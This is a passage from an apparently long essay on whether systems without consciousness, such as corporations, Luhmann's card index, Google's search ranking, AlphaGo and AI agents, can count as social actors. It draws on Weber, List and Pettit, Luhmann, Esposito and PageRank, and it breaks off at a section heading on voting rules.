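# Whether systems without consciousness can be social actors

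## What it means to be a social actor, and where consciousness comes in

A newspaper that writes "The company denied that it had known of the fault" treats the company as a social actor, meaning something that acts among others who also act. A press officer typed the denial and a lawyer may have edited it, and neither need have known about the fault. But readers attribute the denial to the company, not to either of them. It remains the company's denial even if the press officer resigns the next day, and if it turns out to be false, the customers will sue the company.

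When a company denies something, what makes the company, and not only its staff, the one who denies it? The same question arises for states that make threats, search engines that answer questions and AI agents that run errands. (An AI agent is a language model that a developer has connected to tools and runs in a loop, so that it acts over many steps towards a task. A language model is a program trained on text to continue text.) Hardly anyone thinks that a company or a search engine feels anything, and most people doubt that AI agents do. Philosophers, sociologists and lawyers disagree about whether such things can still be actors, and they often mean different things by "actor", "agent" and "conscious".

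### Weber and subjective meaning

The classic case against treating companies as actors comes from Max Weber (1864–1920), one of the founders of sociology. In *Definition of Sociology*, he counts behaviour as action only "when and insofar as the acting individual attaches a subjective meaning to it". Action is social when, because of that meaning, the individual takes account of what others do and acts accordingly. For example, a driver who slows down because the road is steep is acting, but she is acting socially if she slows down because she expects the car ahead to turn.

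On this definition, neither a machine nor a company can act. Weber thought we can understand a machine only through the purposes of the people who make and use it. Lawyers may find it convenient, even indispensable, to treat a corporation or a state as if it were a person with rights and duties, but for the sociologist there are only individuals, whose acts combine. The newspaper's sentence is then shorthand for what the directors, the lawyer and the press officer did.

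Weber's own text qualifies this result in two places. He noticed that people orient their conduct to their ideas of the state or the corporation, and he thought the influence of these ideas was powerful and often decisive. So even if the company does nothing, the belief that it does things partly causes what its customers and employees do. He also conceded that most people act out of habit or impulse, half-conscious or quite unconscious of what their action means, and that action with a fully conscious meaning is a marginal case. "Subjective meaning" therefore cannot simply be awareness of what one is doing at the moment of doing it. Weber still needed a mind for the meaning to belong to, but his definition does not settle how much of a mind is required or whether it has to be one that feels.

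### Talking, wanting and answering for it

"Social actor" can mean someone or something that takes part in communication, pursues goals, or is answerable for what it does. A human adult who denies something is a social actor in all three senses. Others treat her words as a message and reply to them. She pursues a goal, such as keeping her job. Others can also ask for her reasons, and blame or punish her if the denial was a lie. Something nonhuman can be a social actor in one of these senses but not another.

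A wolf stalking a deer pursues a goal and adjusts to what the deer does, but it makes no promises and owes no explanations. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann described communication as a chain of events that minds are not part of. If he was right, communication may require even less than the wolf has.

Answerability can be divided further. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, separates legal personhood, the status of something that can hold rights and duties, from legal agency, the ability to create or change rights and duties through one's actions. A newborn can own a house but can't sell it, because it has legal personhood but almost no legal agency. Moral agency requires still more, since a moral agent must be able to understand moral reasons and respond to them, and so be a fit target of blame. A court can order a company to pay damages without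 deciding whether the company is a moral agent. Likewise, showing that a chatbot takes part in conversations does not show that it wants anything, let alone that anyone could reasonably blame it.

### Felt experience, and what it is not

"Consciousness" here means phenomenal consciousness, or felt experience. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) uses the philosopher Thomas Nagel's well-known formulation, in which a system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. A person feeling a toothache is conscious in this sense, while a tooth presumably is not.

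Consciousness, in the sense of felt experience, differs from intelligence, which concerns what a system can do. Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, gives the example of an ant that learns to find its way home through a desert. The ant is arguably behaving intelligently, and we can say so without deciding whether it feels the heat. Felt experience also differs from self-monitoring. A laptop that measures its own temperature and slows its processor keeps track of its own state, but few would infer that it feels hot. A third distinction is with what the philosopher Ned Block called access consciousness, which a system has when it can use information to reason, speak and control what it does. A chatbot that can bring up what the user wrote ten lines earlier has something like this. Shiller and colleagues expressly exclude access consciousness from what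 they are trying to measure.

In humans all of these usually occur together, which is probably why fluent speech strikes people as a sign of feeling. Whether it is one depends on one's theory of consciousness. Shiller and colleagues treat intelligence and self-modelling as features separate from consciousness in their model, and theories differ in how much weight, if any, they give to each.

### Agents with beliefs and goals

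The usual definition of an agent that pursues goals makes no mention of feeling. Christian List, who developed it with Philip Pettit in their work on group agency, states it in three conditions. An intentional agent, according to List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, has:

- representational states, which encode how things are (its "beliefs");
- motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be (its "desires" or "goals");
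- an ability to act on its surroundings, guided by both kinds of state, so that it pursues its goals in the light of its beliefs.

List's example is fetching tea. He believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea, and goes to the kitchen. The belief and the desire together explain why he goes and make it reasonable. Human agents also have emotions, hopes, fears and the ability to reason about what they ought to do, but the definition does not require any of these. It also does not require an agent to be made of a particular material. List thinks that biological, electronic and social "hardware" can all support agency, where social hardware is people organised into a firm or a court.

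The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test for whether something meets the conditions. We take the intentional stance towards a system when we treat it as having beliefs and desires, work out what it should do given those, and predict that it will do it. Dennett counts anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way as an intentional system. A volcano fails the test because physics and geology predict it better than any guess at what it wants. A chess program passes because its opponent can predict its moves far better by considering what it is threatening than by following the currents through the chip.

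The words "usefully and voluminously" in this test mean that saying a thing "wants" something must yield many predictions that a simpler description would miss. The urge to say it proves little, because people will read motives into almost anything, including simple animated shapes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* notes, citing a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel.

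Dennett and List disagree about what it means for a system to pass the test. For Dennett, being an agent just is being interpretable as one. List is a realist who thinks the three conditions are facts about the system, and that successful interpretation is good but fallible evidence that they hold. This disagreement matters for AI because, if Dennett is right, there is no obvious obstacle to calling a sufficiently predictable program an intentional agent. On the realist view, we would also have to show that the program has internal states that really represent things, and the Stanford entry notes that it is far from obvious that artificial systems do.

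List also answers the view that talk of a company denying something is just shorthand for talk about people. Economists model firms, and scholars of international relations model states, as agents with goals, and he argues that they could not otherwise make sense of what firms and states do. If we have to ascribe a property to something to explain its behaviour, he thinks we are provisionally justified in taking the property to be real. The argument is rightly selective. It covers a firm but not the pedestrians who happen to be on a street, or workers on strike, whose joint action he explains by the agency of each worker. The step from "indispensable" to "real" is contestable. Someone who sides with Weber can reply that we need the shorthand because our knowledge is limited, and that a patient enough observer would find only people. List does not claim certainty, but he places the burden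 of proof on anyone who says our best theories are wrong about what exists.

### Whether agency needs mental states at all

List's conditions are close to what philosophers call the standard view of agency, on which a movement is an action because mental states cause it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* illustrates this by comparing a blink with a wink. The eyelid moves in much the same way in both, but an intention to catch someone's attention causes the wink.

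A movement is not an action merely because the agent's mental states caused it, as a much-discussed example from Donald Davidson shows. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope, and the thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens and the man falls. His desire caused the movement, but loosening his grip was not something he did. The states must therefore cause the movement "in the right way", and explaining that phrase is the hardest problem for the standard theory. The theory does not, however, require felt experience. When critics point to skilled driving, which people manage without thinking about it, defenders answer that an agent's beliefs and intentions can guide what it does without conscious deliberation. The theory does require states with content, which makes its application to machines controversial.

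Others drop mental states from the definition altogether. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) proposes three criteria for agency. An agent is interactive if it responds to a stimulus by changing its state, autonomous if it can change its state without a stimulus, and adaptable if it can change the rules by which its state changes. A spam filter could meet all three because it sorts incoming messages, deletes old ones unprompted, and revises its sorting rules when users correct it. Whether it counts as an agent depends on the level of abstraction, which is the set of features used to describe it. To a user, the filter changes its own rules. An engineer who can see the learning procedure might say that the procedure stays the same and only the numbers in it change, in which case the filter isn't adaptable.

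Floridi and Sanders accept that software and organisations can be moral agents of a sort, able to do good or evil without having mental states or being responsible for what they do. They call this "mind-less morality". In a more recent lecture, announced in the Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Floridi describes AI as a new kind of agency that works without understanding or intention.

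The criteria may be too broad. In *From AI to Octopi and Back*, Figà-Talamanca points out that an octopus's tentacles meet them, but argues that a tentacle is not an agent. Floridi and Sanders could accept the tentacle as an agent at some level of abstraction, but the more such cases they accept, the less we learn about a chatbot by calling it an agent. A definition of agency that doesn't require mental states can also still exclude machines. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues define a minimal agency that bacteria have because they regulate their exchanges with their surroundings to sustain themselves. This definition excludes computers because it requires a metabolism.

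Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, treat agency as something people settle in their dealings with one another, not as a property of the individual system, and as something that can vary with the observer and the legal setting. They also warn that a firm that persuades the public that its model is an agent may shift blame from itself to the model. One can take this warning seriously without accepting their theory, because firms have an incentive to shift blame whichever definition of agency is correct.

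### How sure anyone can be

Many people assume that current AI systems are not conscious, but this has not been established. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults how likely it was that AI systems already had subjective experience (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). The median answer was 1% among researchers and 5% among the public. The means were about 12% and 16%, so some respondents must have given much higher figures. For 2034, the medians rose to 25% and 30%.

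These numbers reflect opinion, and publishing in machine learning does not make anyone an authority on consciousness. The same survey also found, more relevantly for social actors, that most of the public thought an AI system would need subjective experience to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. There was no capability on the questionnaire that most of the researchers thought required it.

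Shiller and colleagues tried to weigh the evidence for consciousness in different systems, using a model with 13 perspectives on consciousness and 206 indicators, from being made of carbon compounds to solving visual puzzles. For most of the indicators, experts estimated how likely each system was to have them. The model then calculated the probability of consciousness on each perspective and averaged the results, giving more weight to perspectives that other experts found more plausible. The evidence was against consciousness in the language models of 2024, though not decisively, and much less strongly than for ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s. It strongly favoured consciousness in chickens. Shiller and colleagues urge caution about the exact probabilities, and the comparisons between systems are probably more trustworthy.

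Both studies concern systems from 2024, and AI systems have become far more capable since. How much this matters again depends on the theory of consciousness, because greater capability is primarily greater intelligence. For theorists who tie consciousness to living bodies, it may hardly matter. Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* (2026) lists Seth, Block and John Searle among the prominent theorists who think conscious AI is far off, if it is possible at all. By contrast, Henry Shevlin, cited in the 2026 newsletter *Functional emotions and the Pope's encyclical on AI*, regards certainty that AI lacks consciousness as dogmatism, not scientific consensus.

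The useful question is therefore what these systems can still be if they are not conscious. An answer would keep much of its value even if some AI system turned out to be conscious. If a thing with no feelings can take part in a conversation or pursue a goal, then a thing organised the same way that also has feelings can do so too. However, people ought to treat it differently. List thinks there might then be a case for giving such a system a stronger moral status, a prospect he called very hypothetical in 2021.

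## A card index and a search engine: communicating with something that does not think

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann (1927–1998) argued that communication between people does not transfer thoughts. He held that thoughts stay in the heads of those who think them, so whatever passes between two people must be something else. People usually picture a speaker putting a thought into words and, if all goes well, the listener ending up with the same thought. If that picture is right, a thing without thoughts has nothing to communicate. Luhmann's theory of communication hardly mentions machines, but other sociologists have since used it to ask whether a machine can take part in communication without thinking.

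### Information, utterance and understanding

For Luhmann, a communication is a single event that joins three selections: information, utterance and understanding. Baraldi, Corsi and Esposito (2021) illustrate them in *Unlocking Luhmann*, a glossary of his theory, with the remark that it is raining today. The information is that it is raining, selected from the many things the speaker could have mentioned. The utterance is her saying so. She could have kept quiet, but she had some reason to speak, perhaps to answer a question or to hint that she would rather stay at home. Understanding occurs when the listener distinguishes the fact that it is raining from her saying so. All three are selections because each could have turned out otherwise.

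Communication requires understanding. A book that nobody reads communicates nothing. The listener must also take what he hears as an utterance. When someone's stomach grumbles, we learn that they are hungry, but we don't take the sound as an utterance. Baraldi and colleagues count this as perception rather than communication.

But the understanding does not have to be correct. A man waves his hand to chase away a fly, and a woman across the street thinks he is saying goodbye. For the sociologist Elena Esposito, who applied Luhmann's theory to algorithms, this is a communication even though the man had nothing to say. *Artificial Communication?* (Esposito, 2017) gives another example, a shopping list by the Italian poet Eugenio Montale. If a reader takes it for a poem and writes an article about it, communication has taken place, whatever Montale intended. The receiver completes a communication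 without access to what the other person was thinking.

### Why thoughts are not part of the conversation

Suppose Ruth and Paul have planned a walk. At breakfast Ruth asks whether it is still raining, and Paul answers that it's pouring. Ruth says they can always go tomorrow.

The information in Ruth's question is that she wants to know about the rain, not the bus times, and the utterance is her asking Paul when she could have looked out of the window. Paul's reply shows that he has understood the question as a request for a weather report. If he had said "Don't worry, I'm still coming", he would have treated the same words as a doubt about him. His reply is also a new communication. Its information is that the rain is heavy, and its utterance is his choice to say so and to use a strong word for it. In her follow-up, Ruth settles, for the moment, what he has said by treating "pouring" as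 a reason to stay in, and perhaps as a sign that he would like to.

Suppose that Paul was thinking about the toast, and "pouring" was simply the first word that came to him. Ruth is relieved, because she never wanted to go. Neither thought appears in the conversation, which continues from what each of them said. If Paul realises that she has misread him, he can't show her his thought. He can tell her that he would still like to go, but that is another communication, and she can again take it in more than one way.

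Esposito points out that by "understanding" Luhmann meant the sense a remark has for anyone who might take part, so even the understanding in this chain is not, strictly speaking, in Ruth's head. Ruth and Paul's daughter, listening from the next room, could have answered "pouring" by offering them a lift, and the conversation would have continued from a different understanding of the same word.

In Luhmann's terms, an individual mind is a psychic system and a conversation is a small social system. Both are closed, meaning that each produces its next element from its own earlier ones. Thoughts lead to thoughts, and communications to communications. Straeubig's *Let the Machines out* gives the example of someone writing a paper. The writer's firing neurons, her thoughts and her nearly finished draft belong to different systems, which their surroundings have "irritated but not determined". A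 remark can prompt a thought, but what the listener thinks depends on what was already on his mind. Thoughts can also prompt remarks, though most of them don't.

Minds and conversations still meet, but only for an instant. According to Baraldi and colleagues, Paul's answer is briefly an event in both systems, part of his thinking and part of his exchange with Ruth. Then his mind returns to the toast while the conversation moves on to tomorrow. If the two systems did not separate at once, everything anyone thought would have to enter the conversation, and nobody could follow it.

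It would be wrong to conclude that communication can do without minds. If Ruth and Paul fell asleep, the conversation would stop. Esposito accepts the paradox that communication depends totally on consciousness and is also totally independent of it. Layers of rock become informative for society only when a geologist studies them and talks or writes about them, and when someone else pays attention. She has to think in order to do this. But her students do not receive her thoughts, and they may learn something from her lecture that she never had in mind. (By "consciousness", Luhmann and Esposito mean the thoughts and perceptions of a mind. They do not separate these from felt experience.)

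Jesper Tække conveys the general idea with Luhmann's comparison to a house, which cannot be explained by describing only its bricks. The comparison is helpful but understates how unusual the theory is, because bricks are parts of a house, while for Luhmann people are not parts of society. Society consists of communications, and minds belong to its surroundings, as weather and bodies do.

Individual cognition and participation in communication are different things. Someone can master Swedish grammar alone in her room and never take part in a Swedish conversation. Someone else can take part in a meeting while thinking about his holiday, because the others treat his nod as consent and go on to the next item. They attribute an utterance to him, and this makes him a participant. In Luhmann's theory, an action is something that a communication attributes in this way to a person or a company, so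 that people know whom to answer and whom to blame. Luhmann therefore looked for the meaning of an action in what others say next, whereas Weber looked for it in the mind of the person who acts.

Under this definition, the thing to which people attribute an utterance need not have thoughts. Esposito thinks the definition could therefore include algorithms. Luhmann had already tried the idea on something simpler, his card index.

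### Luhmann's card index

Luhmann kept his notes on slips of paper in a *Zettelkasten*, a set of wooden boxes with drawers. In 1981, after 26 years of using this card index, he published an essay about it, which a website for note-takers offers in English as *Improved Translation of “Communications with Zettelkastens”*. In the essay he treats the index as a colleague, writing "we" for himself and the boxes, and reports that the teamwork was only occasionally difficult.

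Luhmann decided against organising his notes by topic, as is usual, because that would have committed him for decades to the way he happened to divide up the world at the start. Instead, he gave each slip a permanent number that fixed its place in the drawer. Slip 57/12 could continue on 57/13. If he later had a thought about a single word on 57/12, he wrote it on a new slip, 57/12a, and put it between the two. That slip could continue on 57/12b or have a branch of its own, 57/12a1. A side remark could grow until hundreds of slips separated two that had once been next to each other.

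Because the numbers never changed, he could also write the numbers of related slips on any slip, wherever they were filed. It then mattered little where he put a new note. A keyword register gave him places to start searching. He would find a slip with no references to or from it again only by luck.

Luhmann gives an example of how such an index can return something that its owner never put in. He asks why museums are empty while exhibitions of Monet or Picasso are overcrowded. Adding the keyword "Picasso" would be useless, because it would lead to no other notes. It works better to look up general words such as "art", "crowd" or "freedom" and follow the references from there. In this case, the references connected the question to a preference for what is available only for a limited time, as an exhibition is. None of the slips Luhmann had written contained this answer, which came from combining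 the question with references he had made for other purposes.

A thousand slips form 499,500 possible pairs, so nobody who writes a slip can consider in advance how it bears on all the others. Luhmann therefore did not try to judge a note's value when he wrote it. Schmidt explains that Luhmann assumed a note's relation to other notes would decide whether it made sense, perhaps only years later. One slip, in a small section about the index itself, records the rule that any chance idea or accident of reading may go in, and that its connections within the index then decide its value. In a footnote to the essay's discussion of how order can arise from a mixture of order and disorder, Luhmann reports that slip 21/13d26g104,1 refers him to self-reference, noise, evolution and three other headings.

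Surprise matters so much to Luhmann because of what he means by information. A message informs someone only if she can compare it with other things it might have been, so she learns nothing from a message she already knows is coming. For its first few years, Luhmann writes, a card index is only a container from which its owner retrieves what he put in. Once it is large and connected enough, it yields more than he expected, and more than he ever stored. The archive interview *Zettels Raum* (2019) reports that Luhmann compared the experience to talking with an intelligent partner.

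He was partly joking, as Esposito notes. But he seems to have been serious when he wrote in the essay that two partners can communicate only if each can surprise the other.

### Meeting one's own choices in a mirror

This condition is connected with what Luhmann, following the American sociologist Talcott Parsons, called double contingency. Something is contingent if it is possible but not necessary. When two people meet, what each of them does is contingent, and each knows that the other's choice depends on their own. For example, when two strangers reach a narrow doorway from opposite sides, each would go first if the other waited, and wait if the other went first. In its pure form the situation has no solution, since both are saying "I'll do what you want if you do what I want". In practice one of them nods, and both can then base their choices on that. For Luhmann, all social order begins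 with this uncertainty and the expectations people form to manage it.

Double contingency requires each side to take account of the other's freedom, so it is not enough for both to be unpredictable. The card index doesn't do this, because it has no alternatives to choose between and no expectations about what Luhmann might do. That leaves the question of why using it felt like dealing with a partner.

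Esposito's answer is "virtual contingency", a concept she develops from Sherry Turkle's studies of robotic toys. Children have always played with dolls as if the dolls understood them, and a toy that reacts to what the child does makes this easier. The child supplies the possibilities, and the toy returns them in a changed form. Esposito compares the effect to a mirror, which reflects only what is really there but lets a woman see herself from an angle she could not otherwise take. She may learn something and may even be surprised, though she is the only observer. In the same way, Luhmann's index returned his own questions and past reading to him in an order he had not foreseen. Esposito concludes that in such cases a person can communicate with a machine that isn't communicating with her.

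A watch informs its owner of the time, but it gives everyone the same information, and if it starts to surprise her, she has it repaired. Esposito observes that the designers of toys and search engines have a harder task than the watchmaker, because they must build something that surprises people usefully while still working properly.

Programs that draw on the behaviour of many people go a step further than the toy or the card index. They give a user possibilities that come from other users, not from herself or the machine. Esposito's model case is Google's search engine.

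### An answer that nobody thought of

Early guides to the web relied on experts who sorted pages into categories. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, instead used the PageRank algorithm, which they and two colleagues described in a 1999 paper. PageRank measures a page's importance by the links to it from other pages, not by its content, and it gives more weight to links from pages that are themselves important. Esposito remarks that this definition of importance is openly circular.

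The circle does no harm, because the definition amounts to a set of equations that a computer can solve. In its usual form, the rank of a page p is

PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(q)/L(q)

Here N is the number of pages, and the sum runs over every page q that links to p. L(q) is the number of links on page q, so each page divides its rank equally among the pages it links to. The constant d, usually 0.85, is the share of rank that passes through links, and every page gets an equal part of the rest. If a reader follows a random link 85% of the time and otherwise jumps to a random page, a page's rank is the share of her time that she spends on it in the long run.

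Take a web of three pages about baking bread, by Ann, Ben and Carla. Ann links to both of the others, Ben links only to Carla, and Carla links only to Ann. With d = 0.85 and N = 3, the equations are:

- Ann = 0.05 + 0.85 × Carla
- Ben = 0.05 + 0.85 × Ann/2
- Carla = 0.05 + 0.85 × (Ann/2 + Ben)

The computer starts by giving every page the same rank. It puts these ranks into the right-hand sides of the equations to get new ones, and repeats this until the ranks stop changing.

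| | Ann | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| After 1 round | 0.333 | 0.192 | 0.475 |
| After 2 rounds | 0.454 | 0.192 | 0.355 |
| After 3 rounds | 0.351 | 0.243 | 0.406 |
| Final values | 0.388 | 0.215 | 0.397 |

Carla ranks first, with two links to her page. Ann and Ben have one each, but Ann ranks far above Ben because her link comes from Carla's page, which links to nobody else. Each baker thought only that one or two other pages were worth a visit, and none of them had this ranking in mind.

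The order also changes in ways that none of them intends. Suppose Ben now prefers Ann's recipes and moves his link from Carla's page to Ann's. Ann's page rises to 0.486 and Carla's falls to 0.257. Ben meant only to recommend a recipe, but his own page also rises, from 0.215 to 0.257. Nobody has added a link to it, but Ann's page now has more rank to pass on.

A real search engine also has to match pages to the words of a query. Esposito explains that Google again relied on what people do. If many links to a page carry the same phrase, Google treats the phrase as a description of the page. By 2016 Google was reporting more than 200 signals, and engineers had added measures of what users click on and how they rephrase their searches. Searches then change the ranking, which in turn affects what people search for and find next. PageRank alone does not learn, since its formula stays the same while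 the links change, but a ranking that adjusts to clicks does learn in a modest sense. Esposito is mainly interested in systems that adjust in this way.

Esposito describes the user's position as "virtual double contingency". The user still sees a reflection, but of other people rather than of herself. Someone who searches for a bread recipe gets a list of results that responds to her question but depends on choices other people made for their own reasons. Nobody had drawn up that list before she searched. Esposito argues that we cannot attribute it to the people who made the links, because they could not know how Google would use them. We also cannot ask what the algorithm meant by the list, because it did not mean anything.

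Esposito passes rather quickly over the company. Google's engineers chose to count links, and they wanted important pages to come first, though they did not choose Carla's page themselves. Someone who complains that Google "buried" her page is attributing a decision to Google, and she isn't simply confused. Esposito would reply that using a thing is not communicating with its maker. Someone who uses a corkscrew, for example, is not communicating with its manufacturer. That seems right for corkscrews, but a search ranking is a less clear case, because Google keeps changing it and people argue with the company about it.

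### Communication without intelligence, and the case of AlphaGo

Esposito concludes from examples like these that engineers succeeded when they gave up a decades-long attempt to reproduce human intelligence, as inventors learned to fly only after they stopped building machines that flapped their wings. Translation programs work without a theory of language, and a recommendation program can suggest songs by comparing listeners, with no knowledge of music. She argues that such programs reproduce the ability to give people new and relevant information when they ask for it, which people used to get from communicating with each other. She therefore prefers the term "artificial communication" to "artificial intelligence."

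Her examples support the contrast if "intelligence" means working the way a human mind works. But if it means what a system can do, as it does when we call an ant intelligent for finding its way home, then a program that translates well is to that extent intelligent, and nobody has to choose between the two descriptions. Her approach is still useful to sociologists, who can find out what an algorithm does in society by looking at what people receive from it and what they do next.

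Her most detailed example is AlphaGo, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind that plays the board game Go. By her account, it began with records of games that amateurs had played online, then improved by playing millions of games against itself. It used the signal that it had won or lost to adjust the scores by which it chose between moves, without the programmers teaching it good moves. In March 2016 it played Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. In one game, its move 37 astonished observers, who said that no human would have played it. Go players later studied the move, came to find it beautiful, and revised their own strategies. In the fourth game, the only one he won, Lee played a surprising move of his own, number 78. AlphaGo had calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a human would play it.

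Esposito sees this as an example of people learning from a program something that neither they nor the program had known. She also thinks the novelty ultimately came from people, since an algorithm can only work out what is implicit in the data they supply.

Parts of this account go too far. Esposito writes that AlphaGo makes no predictions and does not plan in view of its opponent's moves. But the paper that introduced AlphaGo has "tree search" in its title, and a tree search works through possible moves and the possible replies to them. AlphaGo calculated what Lee Sedol might do without having to imagine him as a person. The claim about human data did not hold up well either. In October 2017, two months after her paper appeared, DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which started from the rules alone, learned only from games against itself, and beat the earlier program. Anything that surprised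 players in its moves came from the possibilities of the game, not from other people's choices, as it does with Google.

AlphaGo may not even be an example of communication. The players who studied move 37 learned from it, but people can also learn from things that don't communicate, as geologists do from rock. By Luhmann's definition, the players were communicating with AlphaGo only if they took the move as something it was telling them, rather than something it did to win. Most of the communication seems to have been among the players, in what they said and wrote about the move. AlphaGo fits List's conditions for an intentional agent better than Luhmann's conditions for communication, since it had a representation of the board, something very like a goal, and the means to act on both.

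### Does the index communicate, or does its owner only read?

A simpler description than Luhmann's is that he was reading his own notes. He had written some tens of thousands of them and forgotten most, and he found them again in an unexpected order. But in his theory, reading can be part of communication, since someone who reads a book takes part in a communication with its author. This holds even though the slips can't reply. In *The Reality of the Mass Media*, Luhmann says that technology rules out any interaction between those who broadcast or print and those who watch or read, yet he still counts the mass media as communication. The question is whether he was communicating with anyone or anything besides his earlier self.

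Luhmann's exchange with his card index looks like communication, if communication is whatever produces information that neither side had before. The answer about museums and exhibitions was on none of the slips, and Luhmann had not thought of it when he wrote them. It depended on his question and led him to further questions.

But surprise is not enough to show that communication has taken place. Someone who lays a ruler across a map may discover that three villages lie in a straight line, which the mapmaker never noticed. She has learned something new in response to her own question, but nobody would say that the map had communicated with her. By Luhmann's definition, the utterance is missing. Nobody on the index's side could have said something else or kept quiet, so there is no utterance to distinguish from the information. Esposito concedes this when she writes that the index answers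 queries but does not "want" to communicate.

Luhmann's condition that both partners be able to surprise each other is harder for the index to meet. He says that information arises only in a system that can compare a message with other possibilities. He could do that with a slip from the index, so the index could surprise him. But when he put a new slip into the drawer, the index did not compare it with anything, so he could not surprise the index. He had done the comparing himself when he decided which numbers to write on the slip.

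Scholars in Bielefeld are now publishing Luhmann's index, and anyone can follow its references and be surprised by them. Esposito thinks these readers communicate with Luhmann through the index, not with the index itself, which was a partner only for him. If so, his relation to his own earlier work made it a partner, and the case is closer to the mirror than to a conversation.

Esposito's example of a mistaken greeting gives only limited support to the idea that a card might become an utterance when its reader takes it for one. In her example, a wave at a fly becomes a greeting because someone takes it for one. Esposito notes that both people think, even if only one of them is thinking about the exchange. She also says that such one-sided cases have to remain exceptions, because people could not coordinate their lives if they were common. Luhmann, moreover, made no such mistake about his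 card index, since he knew it did not think.

The search engine is a better candidate for a communication partner than the card index. A woman looking for a recipe sees results shaped by other people's choices, and her own clicks may change what the next person finds, so influence runs in both directions, as it did not with the index. But the ranking only registers her clicks. It does not treat her as someone who might have chosen otherwise and who is waiting to see what it does. The people whose links shaped the answer were not addressing her, and she usually has no idea who they were. She takes part in something social and gets information that no single mind produced, but on Luhmann's strict definition she probably has no partner in it.

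In a 1997 passage that Esposito quotes, Luhmann leaves open whether working or playing with a computer is communication, whether double contingency is present on both sides, and whether sociologists should change the concept of communication to include such cases. Esposito's own 2017 paper doesn't settle the question either. She writes that sociologists may widen the concept or decide that algorithms are not partners in communication, so long as they describe adequately what is going on. The glossary she published with Baraldi and Corsi in 2021 keeps the old definition. Baraldi's entry on communication mentions physical machines only among the things that people can communicate about, alongside chemical elements and biological life.

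In her 2022 book, also called *Artificial Communication*, Esposito is more willing to call algorithms partners. If machines make society more intelligent, she argues, it will be because people have learned to communicate with them, not because the machines have learned to think like people. This is easier to defend than the claim that machines communicate with us, because only the people need to understand anything.

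## The corporation: how a group can hold goals and judgements that its members do not

Unlike a card index, a corporation seems to have several goals. But it is full of people who understand what they are doing, so it isn't obvious why anyone should attribute a goal or a judgement to the corporation itself rather than to them.

### From what people do to what the company decides

The American philosopher Peter French gave an influential answer in 1979. As Fourie summarises it, every corporation has an internal decision structure made up of an organisational flow chart and a set of decision-making rules. The chart shows the company's posts and who answers to whom, and the rules determine what counts as a company decision. Together they combine the intentions and acts of many people into one corporate decision.

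Suppose an engineer at a firm that makes kettles finds a fault in a switch. Under the firm's flow chart, her report goes to the head of safety, who recommends a recall. The finance director estimates the cost, and the board votes for the recall by five to three. We can describe these events as individuals writing a report, giving advice and voting. But because the firm's rules let a majority of the board decide, we can also describe them as the company deciding to recall its kettles. French drew here on Donald Davidson's idea that one event can have several true descriptions, and is someone's action if it is intentional under at least one of them.

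The company's reason for the recall can also differ from anyone's motive for supporting it. One director may have voted yes to embarrass the finance director, and another to end the meeting sooner. The company's reason is the one that fits its policies, such as a policy of not selling dangerous products.

A firm's flow chart may have little to do with how it really decides, and the account works only where people follow the rules. A more serious problem is that Max Weber, who thought that only individuals act, could have accepted the description of the company deciding as shorthand for what the directors did. If a company always judged as most of its directors did, it would be hard to say what he had left out. A better test is whether a company can reach a judgement that its members reject.

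### Three workers and a pay rise

Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, describes such a case. The employees of a company that they own themselves must decide whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on protection against electric shocks. They have agreed to decide by answering three questions: whether the danger is serious, whether the protection would work, and whether they can bear the loss of pay. Anyone who answers yes to all three should favour giving up the rise, and anyone who answers no to even one should oppose it. If there are three workers, here called Dora, Eli and Femi, their views might be these:

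| | Serious danger? | Effective protection? | Bearable loss? | Give up the rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Eli | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Femi | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each worker is consistent. But if the company adopts the majority view in every column, it accepts all three premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. This can happen because a different pair of workers accepts each premise, and no worker accepts all three.

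Under what Pettit calls the conclusion-centred procedure, the workers would vote only on the last question and would keep their pay rise. Under the premise-centred procedure, a chairperson takes a show of hands on each of the three premises, and the decision is whatever follows logically from those results. The company then buys the protection, although every member thinks it should not.

Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager first noticed the problem in courts. A court should find a defendant liable for breach of contract only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. One of three judges may accept both points, while another accepts only that the contract was valid and the third accepts only that there was a breach. If the judges vote directly on liability, the defendant wins two to one. If they vote on each point separately, both points pass two to one, which makes him liable. Pettit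 calls the general problem the discursive dilemma, because it can arise in any group whose members reason together about connected questions.

Pettit argues that a group can reach inconsistent judgements even if it votes only on policies and leaves its members' reasons private, because past decisions serve as premises for later ones. He imagines a political party that resolves in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it must decide whether to spend more on everything else. One member wants no tax rise, more for defence and cuts elsewhere. Another also wants no tax rise, but would cut defence and spend more elsewhere. A third would raise taxes and spend more on both. Each member has a workable budget. Yet by two votes to one each time, the party promises to keep taxes down, spend more on defence and spend more on everything else, which the government cannot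 do without borrowing.

Pettit says that if the party leaves its promises as they are, it will become a laughing-stock, and members who act on those promises cannot all be advancing one purpose. The party could refuse the extra spending, which a majority supported in September, or accept it and drop the promise on taxes, though most members still oppose a tax rise. To be consistent, it must therefore overrule a majority on something. It can sometimes do this by reversing an earlier decision. But if it always did so, nobody could rely on its announcements, so it must often decide new questions according to its earlier commitments, whatever most members now think.

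### Why no cleverer voting rule will help

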